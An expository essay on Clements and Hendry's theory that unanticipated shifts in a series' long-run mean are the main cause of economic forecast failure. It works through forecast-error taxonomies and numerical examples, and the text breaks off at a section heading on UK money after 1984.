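# Location shifts as the main cause of forecast failure, and what they imply for learned research judgment

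## Forecast failure and the terms needed to explain it

Economic forecasters try to predict quantities such as output, inflation, unemployment or consumer spending months or years ahead. Finance ministries and central banks do much of this with econometric models, which are sets of equations whose coefficients economists estimate from past data. These models have repeatedly been wrong, sometimes for years in a row. From the early 1990s, the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry developed a theory that traced the worst failures mainly to shifts in the long-run average of a series, after which the model keeps predicting the old average. They gave much less weight to the faults economists usually suspect, such as missing variables or badly estimated coefficients. Models trained to predict which research projects will succeed may face a similar problem, because the share of projects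 that succeed can also shift.

Hendry (2005), in *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*, observed that naive rules such as "next quarter will be like this one" have often forecast better than econometric models, and that economists were already discussing such problems in the 1920s. The work began with this puzzle. A model ought to make smaller errors because it contains information about causes and about how slowly an economy responds to them, while a naive rule contains almost none. For the United Kingdom, Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, list the stagflation of the 1970s, the consumer boom of the 1980s and the depth of the recession of the early 1990s among the events that forecasters missed.

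Hendry described one of his own early forecast failures in an interview with Ericsson (2016), *Economic Forecasting in Theory and Practice*. In late 1967, while writing his doctoral thesis, he used a small model of the UK economy to forecast consumers' expenditure for the next two quarters. The Chancellor of the Exchequer then threatened to raise Purchase Tax, a kind of sales tax, unless people spent less. They spent more, especially on durable goods, before the tax could rise. The Chancellor raised the tax in the following quarter, and spending fell. The model did not represent the threat, the tax rise or people's response to either, and its forecast errors were too large to be due to chance on any statistical test.

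A few years later the American economist Charles Nelson showed that equations predicting a variable from only its own past could forecast better than the FRB–MIT–PENN model, a large model of the US economy. Hendry at first took this to mean that the large models handled timing and delay badly. He told Ericsson that he had misread the result, since Nelson's equations used changes in a variable rather than its level, and such equations almost always forecast better after the variable's mean has shifted.

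### What counts as failure

By Clements and Hendry's definition, forecasts fail when they are significantly less accurate than one would expect from the model's fit to past data or its earlier forecasting record. A forecast can be poor without failing in this sense. It may be worse than a rival's, or the series may be so volatile that the forecast is too vague for the decision that depends on it.

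Forecast failure occurs when a model's forecast errors are much larger than its past errors would lead one to expect. Suppose one model predicts monthly changes in an exchange rate and has always missed by about three percentage points. If it misses by three again, the forecast may be useless to an importer, but this is not forecast failure. Suppose another model predicts the unemployment rate and normally misses by 0.2 points. If it now misses by a full point for four quarters running, that is forecast failure, although its errors are still smaller than those of the exchange-rate model. The usual tests apply the same standard by comparing the average squared forecast error with the error variance expected from the model's past residuals, the parts of the old data that its equations left unexplained.

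The choice of standard matters because a fault that was present all along has already worsened the model's fit, and so lowered the standard that the forecasts have to meet. Some of the theory's conclusions about harmless faults depend on this, and a user who cared only about the size of the errors might rank the causes differently. Clements and Hendry do not always distinguish strictly between standards. In a later survey, *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (2010), they set out to explain forecasts that are inaccurate relative to either the model's own past performance or a competing method, and they attribute both kinds of inaccuracy to the same cause.

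They also distinguish failure before the fact (*ex ante*) from rejection after the fact (*ex post*). In *ex ante* failure, the forecaster made seriously wrong statements about events that had not yet happened, but the model may not be at fault. The latest output figures may have been wrong and the statistical office later revised them, or the forecaster may have assumed an oil price that never materialised. With the correct figures, the same equations may fit the whole period well. *Ex post* rejection means that a valid test, run once the outcomes are known, shows that the model's coefficients did not stay constant over the full period.

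*The Implications for Econometric Modelling of Forecast Failure* (Hendry and Doornik, 1997) argues that whether a forecast made in advance fails depends purely on what happens during the forecast period, so no test on past data can reveal that a failure is coming. It also follows that a failed forecast does not by itself refute the economic theory behind a model, though it does show that the new data differ from the old in some way that the model leaves out.

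### One equation

Most of the terms that the theory needs appear in a single equation, which Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, take as their starting point:

y(t) = intercept + slope × y(t−1) + error

Let y(t) be the unemployment rate in quarter t, and let y(t) = intercept + slope × y(t−1) + error. The intercept is a constant that enters every quarter. The slope is a coefficient, here between −1 and 1, that measures how strongly this quarter's rate depends on last quarter's. The error is the unpredictable part of the quarter's rate, and it averages zero. For now, let this equation also be the data generation process, the real mechanism that produces the figures. In practice a forecaster has only a model of that mechanism, with estimates in place of the true values.

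If the series has settled down, its average is the same this quarter as last. Take averages on both sides of the equation and the error drops out:

mean = intercept + slope × mean

Solving for the mean gives

mean = intercept / (1 − slope)

The equilibrium mean is the long-run value around which a variable moves and to which it tends to return. The Economics Observatory, a British website that explains economics, gives a 5% unemployment rate as an example. An intercept of 1 and a slope of 0.8 would produce this rate, since 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5. In larger models, the equilibrium usually concerns a combination of variables. Clements and Hendry mention the savings rate, the real interest rate and the velocity of circulation, which is the rate at which money changes hands.

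Now replace the intercept by (1 − slope) × mean, which is the same number, and rearrange:

y(t) − mean = slope × (y(t−1) − mean) + error

The process is unchanged, but its two numbers now have separate roles. The mean is the value the variable is heading towards, and the slope is the fraction of the present gap that will remain next quarter. Suppose unemployment is 7% at the forecast origin, the date when the forecaster makes the forecast. The gap from the 5% mean is then 2 points. Next quarter 0.8 of that gap remains, so the forecast is 6.6%. The forecasts after that are 6.28% and about 6.02%, and they continue down towards 5%. In general, the gap that remains h quarters ahead is the slope raised to the power h, times the gap at the origin.

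A model whose forecasts move back in this way towards an estimated equilibrium mean is called an equilibrium-correction model. The class is very large and, according to Clements and Hendry, includes ordinary regressions, vector autoregressions (systems in which each variable depends on the past values of all of them) and the general-equilibrium models that many central banks use.

The "no change" rule is the same equation with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The formula for the mean then becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A forecaster who follows the rule assumes no level to which unemployment must return, and so cannot be wrong about that level.

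A location shift is a change in the mean of a variable's distribution. Clements and Hendry illustrate it with a variable that averages zero and falls between −1 and 1 about two-thirds of the time. After the shift, the whole distribution is so far to the right that values between −2 and 2 hardly ever occur, and zero, previously the best forecast, is a very bad one. In the unemployment example, the equilibrium mean is the intercept divided by 0.2, so any change in the intercept changes the mean by five times as much. A rise in the intercept from 1 to 1.4 raises the mean from 5% to 7%.

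After a location shift, observations cluster around a new mean, so forecasts based on the old mean keep missing in the same direction. This distinguishes a shift from the occasional extreme values that financial economists often allow for with fat-tailed distributions. In those distributions, large shocks are rare but possible, and the next one may well have the opposite sign.

A location shift also differs from other changes in the mechanism. The relation between a variable and its past can change with or without a change in the variable's mean, and Hendry uses "location shift" only when the mean changes too. Older papers use the term "deterministic shifts", after a model's deterministic terms, which are the intercepts and trends whose future values the forecaster knows in advance.

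### Two theories of forecasting

The older theory of economic forecasting rests on assumptions that textbooks often left unstated. Clements and Hendry (2008) spell them out in *Macro-Economic Forecasting and Modelling*, a review written in the mid-1990s that circulates in a copy with a later date. The theory assumes that the mechanism generating the data does not change over time, that the series are stationary (meaning roughly that their averages and variability stay the same), and that the forecasting model matches the mechanism. Under these assumptions, the best forecast is the conditional expectation, which is the average of the possible outcomes given everything known at the time. It is right on average, and no other forecast has a smaller average squared error.

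If the future resembles the data used to build a model, an economist can make the best possible forecasts by finding the variables that really cause the outcome, specifying the equations correctly and estimating them well. Forecast failure should then hardly ever happen, except by bad luck.

Clements and Hendry assumed, more realistically, that the economy shifts at times nobody anticipates, that the data are inaccurate and incomplete, and that the model is wrong in ways its builder does not know. Most of the older guarantees then no longer hold. The conditional expectation averages over the past distribution, but after a shift the outcomes come from a different one. So one can no longer prove that a well-specified model will forecast better than a badly specified one, or that a variable that matters will forecast better than one that does not. Clements and Hendry add that a model may forecast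 badly after a shift and still be right about what a tax cut would do, and that the reverse can also happen.

In this theory, a shift causes forecast failure only when the model leaves it out. If the model included the shift, say through a term that switches on at the right date, its coefficients would stay constant and there would be no break. Clements and Hendry point out in their 2010 survey that whether a structural break occurs depends on the model as much as on the economy. "The mean moved" is therefore shorthand for "the mean moved and the model did not include the move".

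### How the result came about

Ericsson dates the turning point in Hendry's thinking to 1991, when a committee of the UK Parliament was looking into several years of bad Treasury forecasts and asked Hendry to advise. The Treasury was using a type of equation that he and three colleagues had introduced in 1978 under the name "error-correction models". Hendry explained to Ericsson that the Building Societies Act of 1986 had made credit much easier to get, and that for about three years consumers spent more than they earned. The equations kept predicting a return to the old relation between spending and income, as if the excess were temporary. Hendry accepted that the poor forecasts were partly his fault. He and others later renamed the models "equilibrium-correction" models, because they do not correct errors when the equilibrium has moved.

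The committee received dozens of studies of why forecasts had gone wrong but almost no theory, so Hendry began to work on a theory with Clements. Their first joint paper, in 1993, was about how to measure forecast accuracy, and it was so controversial that the published comments ran longer than the paper. By 1994 they had a first version of a scheme that splits a forecast error into its sources. While presenting an early draft at a seminar, Hendry was astonished to notice that the term for a changed slope was multiplied by the gap between the latest data and the equilibrium mean. The deviation form of the equation above shows why. If unemployment is exactly at its equilibrium mean of 5% at the forecast origin, the gap is zero, so a changed slope adds nothing to the forecast error, but a changed mean still does.

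Two books set out the theory at length. *Forecasting Economic Time Series* (Clements and Hendry, 1998) drops the assumption of a correct model in an unchanging economy and examines which earlier conclusions still hold. *Forecasting non-stationary economic time series* (Clements and Hendry, 1999) focuses on forecast failure, with a chapter on deterministic shifts and others on possible remedies. More recently, *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2025) applies this work to UK consumer price inflation, which climbed from mid-2021 and exceeded 9% in 2022, while the Bank of England made large forecast errors.

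The main cause of systematic forecast failure in economics is an unanticipated location shift, which is a change in a series' mean that the forecasting model does not include.

Systematic errors keep the same sign quarter after quarter as the forecast origin moves forward, so they do not average out. A single large miss at the moment of the shift is not systematic, and no method can avoid it without foreseeing the shift. Clements and Hendry do not claim to foresee shifts, and their theory is about the forecasts made after a shift has happened.

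Calling location shifts the main cause of forecast failure leaves room for other causes. Clements and Hendry rank mistakes in a model's own deterministic terms next in importance, such as leaving out a trend that the data contain. In describing the 1999 book's findings, they also say that the shifts interact with faults in the model and its estimation, so those faults still matter on their account. Ranking location shifts first rests on two claims. The first is that a shifted mean biases forecasts while most other faults only add scatter, which anyone can check with algebra. The second, which algebra cannot settle, is that the means of economic series move often enough and far enough to account for the failures on record.

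## How a forecast error divides into its sources

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, and several faults may contribute to it at once. The economy may have changed after the forecaster published, the model may already have been wrong, its estimates may have been imprecise, or the latest data may have been inaccurate. Clements and Hendry rewrite the error as a sum of terms, each with one cause, to see which faults can make forecasts miss repeatedly in the same direction. They call this sum a forecast-error taxonomy. Hendry derives eight terms in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting* (2008), the text of a 1993 presidential address to the Royal Economic Society, and lists the same eight in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* (2000).

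Once the terms are separate, we can work out the average of each. Terms whose average isn't zero bias the forecasts, and the rest only add scatter.

### One variable

Take the equation for a single variable again, in deviation form. Up to the forecast origin T, the variable has equilibrium mean m and slope b. Just after the forecaster publishes, the mean becomes m∗ and the slope b∗, and both then stay at their new values. Both slopes lie between −1 and 1, so the variable still tends to return to a mean. The outcome h periods ahead is

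y(T+h) = m∗ + (b∗)ʰ × (y(T) − m∗) + accumulated shocks

The accumulated shocks are the unpredictable errors of the h periods, each multiplied by the new slope once for every period since it struck.

The forecaster does not know that anything has changed, and does not know the old values exactly either. The forecast uses an estimated mean m̂, an estimated slope b̂ and a measured starting value ŷ(T), which may differ from the true y(T):

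forecast = m̂ + b̂ʰ × (ŷ(T) − m̂)

Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives the error, but with all the causes mixed together. To separate them, imagine four other forecasters, each with one handicap more than the one before:

- One knows the new mean and slope, and predicts m∗ + (b∗)ʰ × (y(T) − m∗).
- One knows only the old mean and slope, and predicts m + bʰ × (y(T) − m).
- One has a faulty model but unlimited old data to estimate it from. The estimates settle on values mₚ and bₚ, which may differ from m and b, and the prediction is mₚ + bₚʰ × (y(T) − mₚ).
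- One has the actual estimates m̂ and b̂ but the correct starting value, and predicts m̂ + b̂ʰ × (y(T) − m̂).

Adding and subtracting these four predictions between the outcome and the actual forecast leaves the error unchanged but splits it into five differences, each between one term and the next.

The outcome differs from the best-informed prediction only by the accumulated shocks.

Between the forecaster who knows the new values and the one who knows the old, the difference is due entirely to the change in the economy. Write y(T) − m∗ as (y(T) − m) − (m∗ − m) and collect terms. The difference is then

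(1 − (b∗)ʰ) × (m∗ − m) + ((b∗)ʰ − bʰ) × (y(T) − m)

The changed mean now stands in one product and the gap between the starting value and the old mean in the other. The same rearrangement gives the cost of the faulty model,

(1 − bₚʰ) × (m − mₚ) + (bʰ − bₚʰ) × (y(T) − m)

and the cost of having to estimate it,

−(1 − b̂ʰ) × (m̂ − mₚ) − (b̂ʰ − bₚʰ) × (y(T) − mₚ)

A wrong starting value accounts for the remaining difference, −b̂ʰ × (ŷ(T) − y(T)).

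The sum of these eight terms is exact. Hendry then simplifies the terms that contain estimates. He drops products of two estimation errors and replaces the error in the h-th power of the slope with its first-order approximation, h × bₚʰ⁻¹ × (b̂ − bₚ).

### Several variables

Forecasters usually predict several variables together. In the vector form, y is a list of variables and φ is the list of their means. The slope becomes the matrix Π, a square table of coefficients in which each entry gives the response of one variable to the past value of another. The number 1 becomes the identity matrix I, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged. The steps of the derivation are otherwise the same.

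| Source | Term | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Changed mean | (I − (Π∗)ʰ)(φ∗ − φ) | not zero if the mean has moved |
| Changed dynamics | ((Π∗)ʰ − Πʰ)(y(T) − φ) | zero |
| Mis-specified mean | (I − Πₚʰ)(φ − φₚ) | zero if the model fits the latest mean |
| Mis-specified dynamics | (Πʰ − Πₚʰ)(y(T) − φ) | zero |
| Estimation of the mean | −(I − Πₚʰ)(φ̂ − φₚ) | about zero over many samples |
| Estimation of the dynamics | −F(h)(Π̂ − Πₚ) | about zero if shocks are symmetric |
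| Forecast origin | −(Πₚʰ + C(h))(ŷ(T) − y(T)) | zero if the data are right on average |
| Accumulated shocks | e(T+h) + Π∗e(T+h−1) + … + (Π∗)ʰ⁻¹e(T+1) | zero |

C(h) is the first-order effect of the estimation errors on the h-th power of the matrix. F(h) combines that effect with the gap at the origin, and to write it Hendry stacks the entries of Π̂ − Πₚ in a single column. The terms above agree with the derivation in Hendry's address, but the table in his 2000 paper differs in two details. In the table, the estimation errors are deviations from the true values rather than from the limits φₚ and Πₚ, which counts mis-specification twice unless the model is correct, and the forecast-origin term has the opposite sign.

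Most economic series grow, so they have no fixed mean. Hendry therefore applies the taxonomy to transformed series, which are either combinations that do not drift, such as the savings rate, or period-to-period changes. A "mean" in the table can thus be an average growth rate, and a lasting fall in productivity growth counts as a changed mean, just as a lasting rise in unemployment does.

In a model with several variables, a shift in one variable's mean can also bias the forecasts of another variable whose own mean has not changed. Suppose the first variable responds with a coefficient of 0.3 to last period's gap between the second variable and its mean. If the second variable's mean rises by 4, its latest value is 4 lower relative to its mean than the model assumes. The first variable will then be 1.2 lower than forecast next period, on average. This spillover fades at longer horizons, as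 the second variable approaches its new mean.

### The average of each term

The accumulated shocks average zero because any predictable part of them would belong in the equation.

A change in the dynamics contributes a fixed number times y(T) − m to the forecast error. Before the change, the variable was above m at some forecast origins and below it at others, and the gap averaged zero. Multiplying the gap by any fixed number leaves its average at zero. The term for mis-specified dynamics has the same form, so it also averages zero. A model with the wrong slope overstates or understates how long a gap will last, but it does so for gaps in both directions.

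This requires that the variable has settled around m by the forecast origin, with no recent shift still affecting it, and that the change in the slope is independent of the gap between y(T) and m. The taxonomy treats the new slope as a given number, but if slopes tended to change during booms, when y(T) is above m, the product would not average zero. The average is also over many origins. For a single forecast from a known starting point away from the mean, a changed slope gives an error in a definite direction. Hendry says in the address that the effect grows with the gap but dies out as the horizon lengthens, because high powers of both slopes are close to zero.

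Estimating the dynamics needs a separate argument, because the forecaster estimates the slope from the same series that ends in y(T), and estimates from short series tend to be biased. Hendry pairs every possible history of shocks with its mirror image, in which each shock has the opposite sign. If the shocks are symmetric, both histories are equally likely. The estimated slope is the same in both, because it depends on products of pairs of observations, and reversing both signs leaves each product unchanged. The gap at the forecast origin has opposite signs in the two histories, so the two forecast errors cancel, and a biased slope need not bias the forecasts. Hendry proves this for a correctly specified model with a mean of zero, and says that it holds only approximately in more complicated cases.

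The mean terms are harder to dismiss, because they are not multiplied by a gap. Hendry sets the mis-specified mean aside because almost every estimation method includes an intercept and makes the past residuals average zero, which pulls the model's mean to that of the data. This works if the mean was constant throughout the sample. Suppose instead that it rose from 10 to 14 near the end and the model leaves out the rise. The residuals can still average zero over the whole sample, but the fitted mean will lie between 10 and 14, too low for the latest years. In their 2010 survey, Clements and Hendry list unmodelled past shifts as one way a mis-specified mean can bias forecasts. They expect careful testing to catch such shifts, since the data that reveal them already exist.

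Errors in estimating the mean average out only over many hypothetical samples, but a forecaster has just one sample. If the estimate is 10.4 when the mean is 10, long-range forecasts will be about 0.4 too high until someone re-estimates the model. Hendry therefore first lists the estimated mean as a possible source of systematic error, along with the mis-specified mean and the forecast origin. He sets the estimated mean aside only for well-specified models with a freely estimated intercept. The estimation error will be small in a large sample.

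Measurement errors at the forecast origin average zero if the statistical office is as likely to overstate the latest figure as to understate it. Hendry assumes this, though he acknowledges that the latest figures are often the worst measured. If first estimates of output are usually too low, forecasts that start from them will usually be too low as well. Correcting the data removes this part of the forecast error.

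Only the changed mean is then left. Without the terms that average zero under any of these assumptions, the average error is

(1 − (b∗)ʰ) × (m∗ − m) + (1 − bₚʰ) × (m − mₚ)

and the second product vanishes if the model had the old mean right. What remains is the distance the mean has moved times the share of that distance that the variable covers in h periods. Better estimation of the old values, more old data or a more accurate starting point cannot reduce it, because none of them contains the new mean.

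### From 10 to 14

Suppose the slope is 0.5 and the mean rises from 10 to 14 just after the forecast, so the intercept in the original equation rises from 5 to 7. To isolate the effect of this change, suppose also that the forecaster knew the old parameter values exactly and measured the starting point correctly.

If the variable stands at 10 at the forecast origin, the forecast is 10 for every period ahead. But the variable now closes half of its remaining distance to 14 each period, so the outcomes average 12, 13 and 13.5 over the first three periods, and the forecasts are too low by 2, 3 and 3.5 on average. The formula gives the same errors, since 1 − 0.5ʰ is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and each is multiplied by the move of 4. At longer horizons the error approaches the full 4.

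The starting value does not affect the errors. With a starting value of 12, the forecasts would be 11, 10.5 and 10.25, the outcomes would average 13, 13.5 and 13.75, and the errors would again be 2, 3 and 3.5. These errors are for forecasts one, two and three periods ahead, all made at the same time. A forecaster who keeps the old parameter values and makes a new one-step forecast every period will keep missing by 2 on average.

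If the mean instead stays at 10 and the slope rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the intercept has to fall from 5 to 2, since 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10. The one-step forecast error is then 0.3 times the gap between the variable and its mean at the forecast origin, plus the shock. From 12, the outcome averages 11.6 and the forecast is 11, so the forecast is 0.6 too low. From 8, the outcome averages 8.4 and the forecast is 9, so it is 0.6 too high. The errors average zero over origins on both sides of 10, although the variable now takes much longer to return to its mean. At two steps, the errors from these origins grow to 0.78 in either direction. At ten steps, they shrink to about 0.2, while the shift in the mean produces an error of almost 4.

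Clements and Hendry ran a more extreme version of this comparison on artificial data for two variables, each depending on the past of both. They changed all the intercepts and slopes by 30 to 100 times the standard deviation of the shocks but kept the means the same. The plotted series look almost identical to unchanged ones. When they instead moved the means by only three standard deviations, the break was clearly visible.

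### Models with predictors

The result also holds without dynamics. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) shows it for an ordinary regression, in which the outcome equals its mean plus a coefficient times each predictor's deviation from its own mean. If the outcome's mean moves by 4, the forecasts are off by 4 on average. The forecasts remain unbiased if only the coefficients change, because the coefficients multiply deviations that average zero.

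A shift in the predictors' means can bias the forecasts even when the outcome's mean does not move, if the model still measures deviations from the old predictor means. Castle and colleagues also say that the forecasts stay unbiased as long as the outcome's mean is unchanged, which is too strong for such a model. For example, if the mean of a predictor with a coefficient of 0.5 rises by 2, the model's predictions rise by 1 on average while the outcomes do not, so the forecasts are 1 too high on average. Castle and Hendry (2011), in *On not evaluating economic models by forecast outcomes*, include the change in the predictor's mean alongside the change in the outcome's mean in the first row of their taxonomy. That taxonomy covers one-step-ahead forecasts of a single variable, using the variable's own past and a predictor from outside the model.

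The two changes can also cancel. Suppose the outcome's mean has moved only because the predictor's mean has, and the model includes the predictor with the right coefficient and its correct new value. The forecast then moves by as much as the outcome does, and there is no bias. Forecasts become biased when the mean of the predictions or the mean of the outcomes moves without an equal change in the other.

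Castle and Hendry's version adds a source that the vector table omits. Analysts often judge a forecast against the first published estimate of the outcome, and any mistake in that estimate counts as forecast error until the statistical office revises it.

### Other ways to divide the same error

The same total error can be divided into terms in more than one way, as Hendry says in the 2000 paper, so the division is partly a choice.

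The case in which the slope rose to 0.8 and the mean stayed at 10 shows how much can depend on this. Divide the one-step error by intercept and slope instead of by mean and slope:

error = (new intercept − old intercept) + (new slope − old slope) × y(T) + shock

The intercept fell by 3, which contributes −3. The slope rose by 0.3 and multiplies a variable that averages 10, which contributes +3. This division gives two large biases that offset each other, while Hendry's gives none. Both are arithmetically correct. The claim that changed slopes do not bias forecasts therefore applies to cases where the intercept also moves, keeping the mean where it was. It does not establish that real economies change in that way. Castle and colleagues concede that their examples treat each parameter as free to move alone, which they think is unlikely in practice.

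When the mean and the slope change together, the error can be divided in more than one way. Suppose the mean goes from 10 to 14 and the slope from 0.5 to 0.8. The average one-step error is 0.8, less than the 2 of the earlier example, because the variable now approaches 14 more slowly. Hendry's division assigns all of the 0.8 to the changed mean, since his term for the mean already contains the new slope. One could just as well calculate the mean term with the old slope, which gives 2, and measure the variable's gap from the new mean in the slope term, which gives −1.2. So a changed slope can make the bias from a moved mean larger or smaller, even though it creates no bias by itself if the mean stays the same. In 2024 Castle, Doornik and Hendry revised the taxonomy to account for changes in the dynamics that themselves move the mean.

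As a check, the appendix to Hendry's address derives the table again from intercepts and slopes. It arrives at the same eight terms, but only after dropping some products of estimation errors with the intercept that he says may not be negligible. *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy* (Hendry and Mizon, 2011) keeps several of the products that the earlier versions leave out and has eleven terms for one-step forecasts. The product of the estimation errors for the mean and the slope shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size, so leaving it out does little harm in a long series.

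When the forecaster must also predict outside variables such as commodity prices, Hendry and Mizon divide the forecast error into 19 terms. They calculate that about 3.3 × 10¹⁷ selections of these terms could produce an error, and conclude that tracing its source must be nearly impossible. But they count each set of terms once for every order in which it can be listed. Without the repeats there are 524,287 sets, still far too many to tell apart using a few bad forecasts. The taxonomy is more useful for working out in advance what each kind of fault would do than for diagnosing a particular error.

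### A version without a model

Everything so far assumes linear equations. Hendry (2005) gives a version that drops this assumption and applies to any forecasting method. It compares predictions in the same way, but describes them by the information they use, without a formula for the mean or the slope. It divides the error in a one-period-ahead forecast into six sources.

| Source | The two things it compares | Average |
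|---|---|---|
| Shock | the outcome, and the best prediction from all relevant information | zero |
| Incomplete information | the best prediction from all relevant information, and the best from the forecaster's information | zero |
| Change | the best prediction from the forecaster's information after the change, and before it | zero unless the mean moves |
| Approximation | the best prediction before the change, and the model's formula with its ideal coefficients | zero for a correct model |
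| Measurement | the formula with accurate data, and with the data available | depends on the data |
| Estimation | the formula with ideal coefficients, and with estimated ones | vanishes only with unlimited data |

Forecasts further ahead have a seventh source, the shocks that strike between the forecast origin and the period before the target.

The row for incomplete information is the main addition. In the vector form, a missing variable has no term of its own and affects the error through the mis-specified mean and dynamics. Here it has its own term, which averages zero whatever the model. Suppose unemployment will be 4% if firms' order books are full and 6% if they are not, each is equally likely, and the forecaster cannot see the order books. The best forecast is 5%, which is always wrong by one point but is too high as often as it is too low. If the chance of full order books then falls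 to a quarter, average unemployment rises to 5.5%, and a forecaster who still predicts 5% is half a point too low on average. Hendry's scheme assigns that half point to the change rather than to the missing information, because a forecaster who knew the new odds would predict 5.5% without seeing the order books.

Without equations, this more general version gives no formula for the size of the bias, so it could not have produced the 2, 3 and 3.5 of the example. Its central result is also nearly true by definition. If the best prediction from given information shifts on average, then the mean of the outcome has shifted, which is what a location shift is. The results for the other rows are more informative. They show that missing information and shocks cannot bias a forecast by themselves, whether or not the model is linear.

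*A General Forecast-error Taxonomy* (Hendry, 2000) shows that the model-free version includes several earlier taxonomies as special cases, among them those for vector autoregressions and equilibrium-correction systems. *Forecasting with Breaks* (Clements and Hendry, 2006) extends the method from the level of a variable to its volatility. Standard models of financial volatility forecast a return to a long-run variance, and they fail in the same way when that variance shifts.

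## What happens to forecasts after the mean moves

After the mean shifts, an equilibrium-correction model's forecast error does not shrink as more data arrive, even though each quarter's forecast starts from the latest figure, which already reflects part of the shift.

### Why the error repeats

With an unchanged slope b, the one-step error after the mean moves from m to m∗ is

(1 − b) × (m∗ − m) + shock

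The latest value is not in this formula because it affects the outcome and the forecast equally, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. New data therefore cannot reduce the bias. In the earlier example, with a slope of 0.5 and a mean that rises from 10 to 14, the one-step forecasts average 10, 11 and 11.5 over the first three quarters. The outcomes rise by the same amounts, so the gap stays at 2. Once the variable has settled at 14, the model predicts a fall to 12 every quarter, but the variable stays at 14. The errors at longer horizons also persist.

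The run of errors looks more regular when the shocks are smaller. If the shocks are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a bias of 2 gives each error a 98% probability of being positive, and the probability of ten positive errors in a row is about 79%. With a slope of 0.9, the same shift produces a one-step bias of only 0.4, and the probability of ten in a row drops to about 1.5%. A shift in a slow-moving variable can be hard to see in one-step errors, even though the long-range forecasts will still be wrong by almost 4.

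A model that was correct before the shift can still forecast badly after it. In their 2016 overview, Castle and colleagues imagine a forecaster who knows the exact equations that generated the past data. As the forecast origin moves forward after the shift, this forecaster's errors keep the same sign.

The run ends when someone changes the model, and routine re-estimation changes it only slowly. If the forecaster re-estimates when a quarter of the observations come from after the shift, the estimated mean will be about 11. With shocks that have a standard deviation of 1, the estimated slope will rise from 0.5 to about 0.85, because a high slope keeps forecasts close to the latest value whether that value is near 10 or near 14. From 14, the model will now predict about 13.5 instead of 12. Castle and colleagues describe this drift of the slope towards one in their 2024 paper. The drift reduces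 the bias by making the model more like a "no change" rule. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2008) point out in *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks* that, in models of several variables, it can also erase the estimated long-run relation between them.

### The first error, and events that do not last

*On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy* (Hendry and Mizon, 1999) points out that even methods that recover quickly from an unforeseen shift get the first forecast after it wrong. The methods differ only from the second forecast on, when the forecaster has seen one surprising figure and must guess what it means.

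Suppose the variable has stood at 10, the forecast was 10, and the published figure is 12. The mean may have risen to 14. A single shock of 2 may have hit a variable whose mean is still 10. Or the statistical office may have made a one-time error, reporting 12 when the true value was 10. The table gives the average errors over three quarters, including the one with the surprise, for the model with a slope of 0.5 and for the "no change" rule.

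| Event | Model's errors | "No change" errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rises to 14 | +2, +2, +2 | +2, +1, +0.5 |
| One shock of 2 | +2, 0, 0 | +2, −1, −0.5 |
| Figure too high by 2 | +2, −1, 0 | +2, −2, 0 |

The model's second forecast is 11 in all three cases. If the surprise was a shock, this forecast is right on average, because the variable then starts to return to 10. Only the shift makes the model's error repeat. Clements and Hendry compare a mistake in the latest figure to a temporary location shift, because it has the same effect at first but disappears when the statistical office revises the data.

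Fat tails do not produce such runs either. One draw may be as distant as the new mean, but the next will most likely fall near the old mean. Clements and Hendry add that in models of financial volatility, one large shock can make another more likely, but the second can have either sign.

Two successive forecast errors have the same sign half the time by chance, so a forecaster also has to consider their size. Castle and colleagues do this for UK inflation after 2021. They first treat a large error as a one-off and correct for it. If the next error is also large and has the same sign, they look for a lasting change. If the errors are growing, they suspect that the trend has changed rather than the level.

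In *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) attribute some of the Bank's errors to shocks that nobody could have predicted and others, which were avoidable, to its slow reaction. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate relative to common benchmarks, as one would expect if much of the error came from shocks that affected every forecasting method. That finding does not show how much a quicker reaction would have reduced the errors.

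### Growth rates and long-run relations

Many macroeconomic models predict growth rates and also contain long-run relations between the levels of several variables. For one variable, such as money, the equation has the form

growth = average growth + response × (last quarter's relation − its equilibrium mean) + shock

The relation might be the logarithm of money minus the logarithm of spending. A response of −0.1 means that if people hold more money than the equilibrium implies, a tenth of the excess disappears in the next quarter.

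Two constants in this equation can shift. Write γ for average growth, μ for the equilibrium mean of the relation and α for the response, with asterisks for the new values. Hendry derives the average one-step error in his 2000 paper:

(γ∗ − γ) − α × (μ∗ − μ)

With many variables, γ and μ become lists and α becomes a table of responses, but the formula has the same form. In their 2010 survey, Clements and Hendry repeat the calculation for one period later and get the same bias from the equilibrium mean, for the same reason as with a single variable. The two parts of the formula could in principle cancel, but Castle and colleagues think this unlikely.

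Hendry (2005), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems*, puts typical numbers into the formula. With a response of −0.1, a rise of 0.5 in the equilibrium mean makes growth about 5 percentage points higher than forecast, quarter after quarter, when ordinary shocks have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Shifts in average growth are usually much smaller. If an economy's growth doubles from 2.5% to 5% a year, the quarterly rate rises by only about 0.6 points, or 0.4 standard deviations. Hendry therefore concentrates on equilibrium means, though he mentions China's growth over the past half century as a case where a shift in average growth would matter.

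A shift in the equilibrium mean also makes growth forecasts less biased at longer horizons, the reverse of the usual pattern. Money holdings grow faster at first as they move to the new level, and the extra growth then fades. The bias in a growth forecast is 5 points for the next quarter but 5 × 0.9³, or about 3.6 points, for the quarter a year ahead. Forecasts of the level get worse at longer horizons, because the missed growth accumulates until the forecast is short by the full 0.5. If average growth changes instead, the bias in growth forecasts does not fade.

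The same bias persists in all equilibrium-correction models, including ordinary regressions, vector autoregressions and models that forecast variances. In the simplest ARCH model, a standard model of financial volatility, the forecast variance equals a long-run level plus a fraction of the gap between the latest squared shock and that level. If the fraction is 0.4 and the long-run variance rises from 1 to 2, the model will understate the variance by 0.6 on average in every period.

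### UK money after 1984
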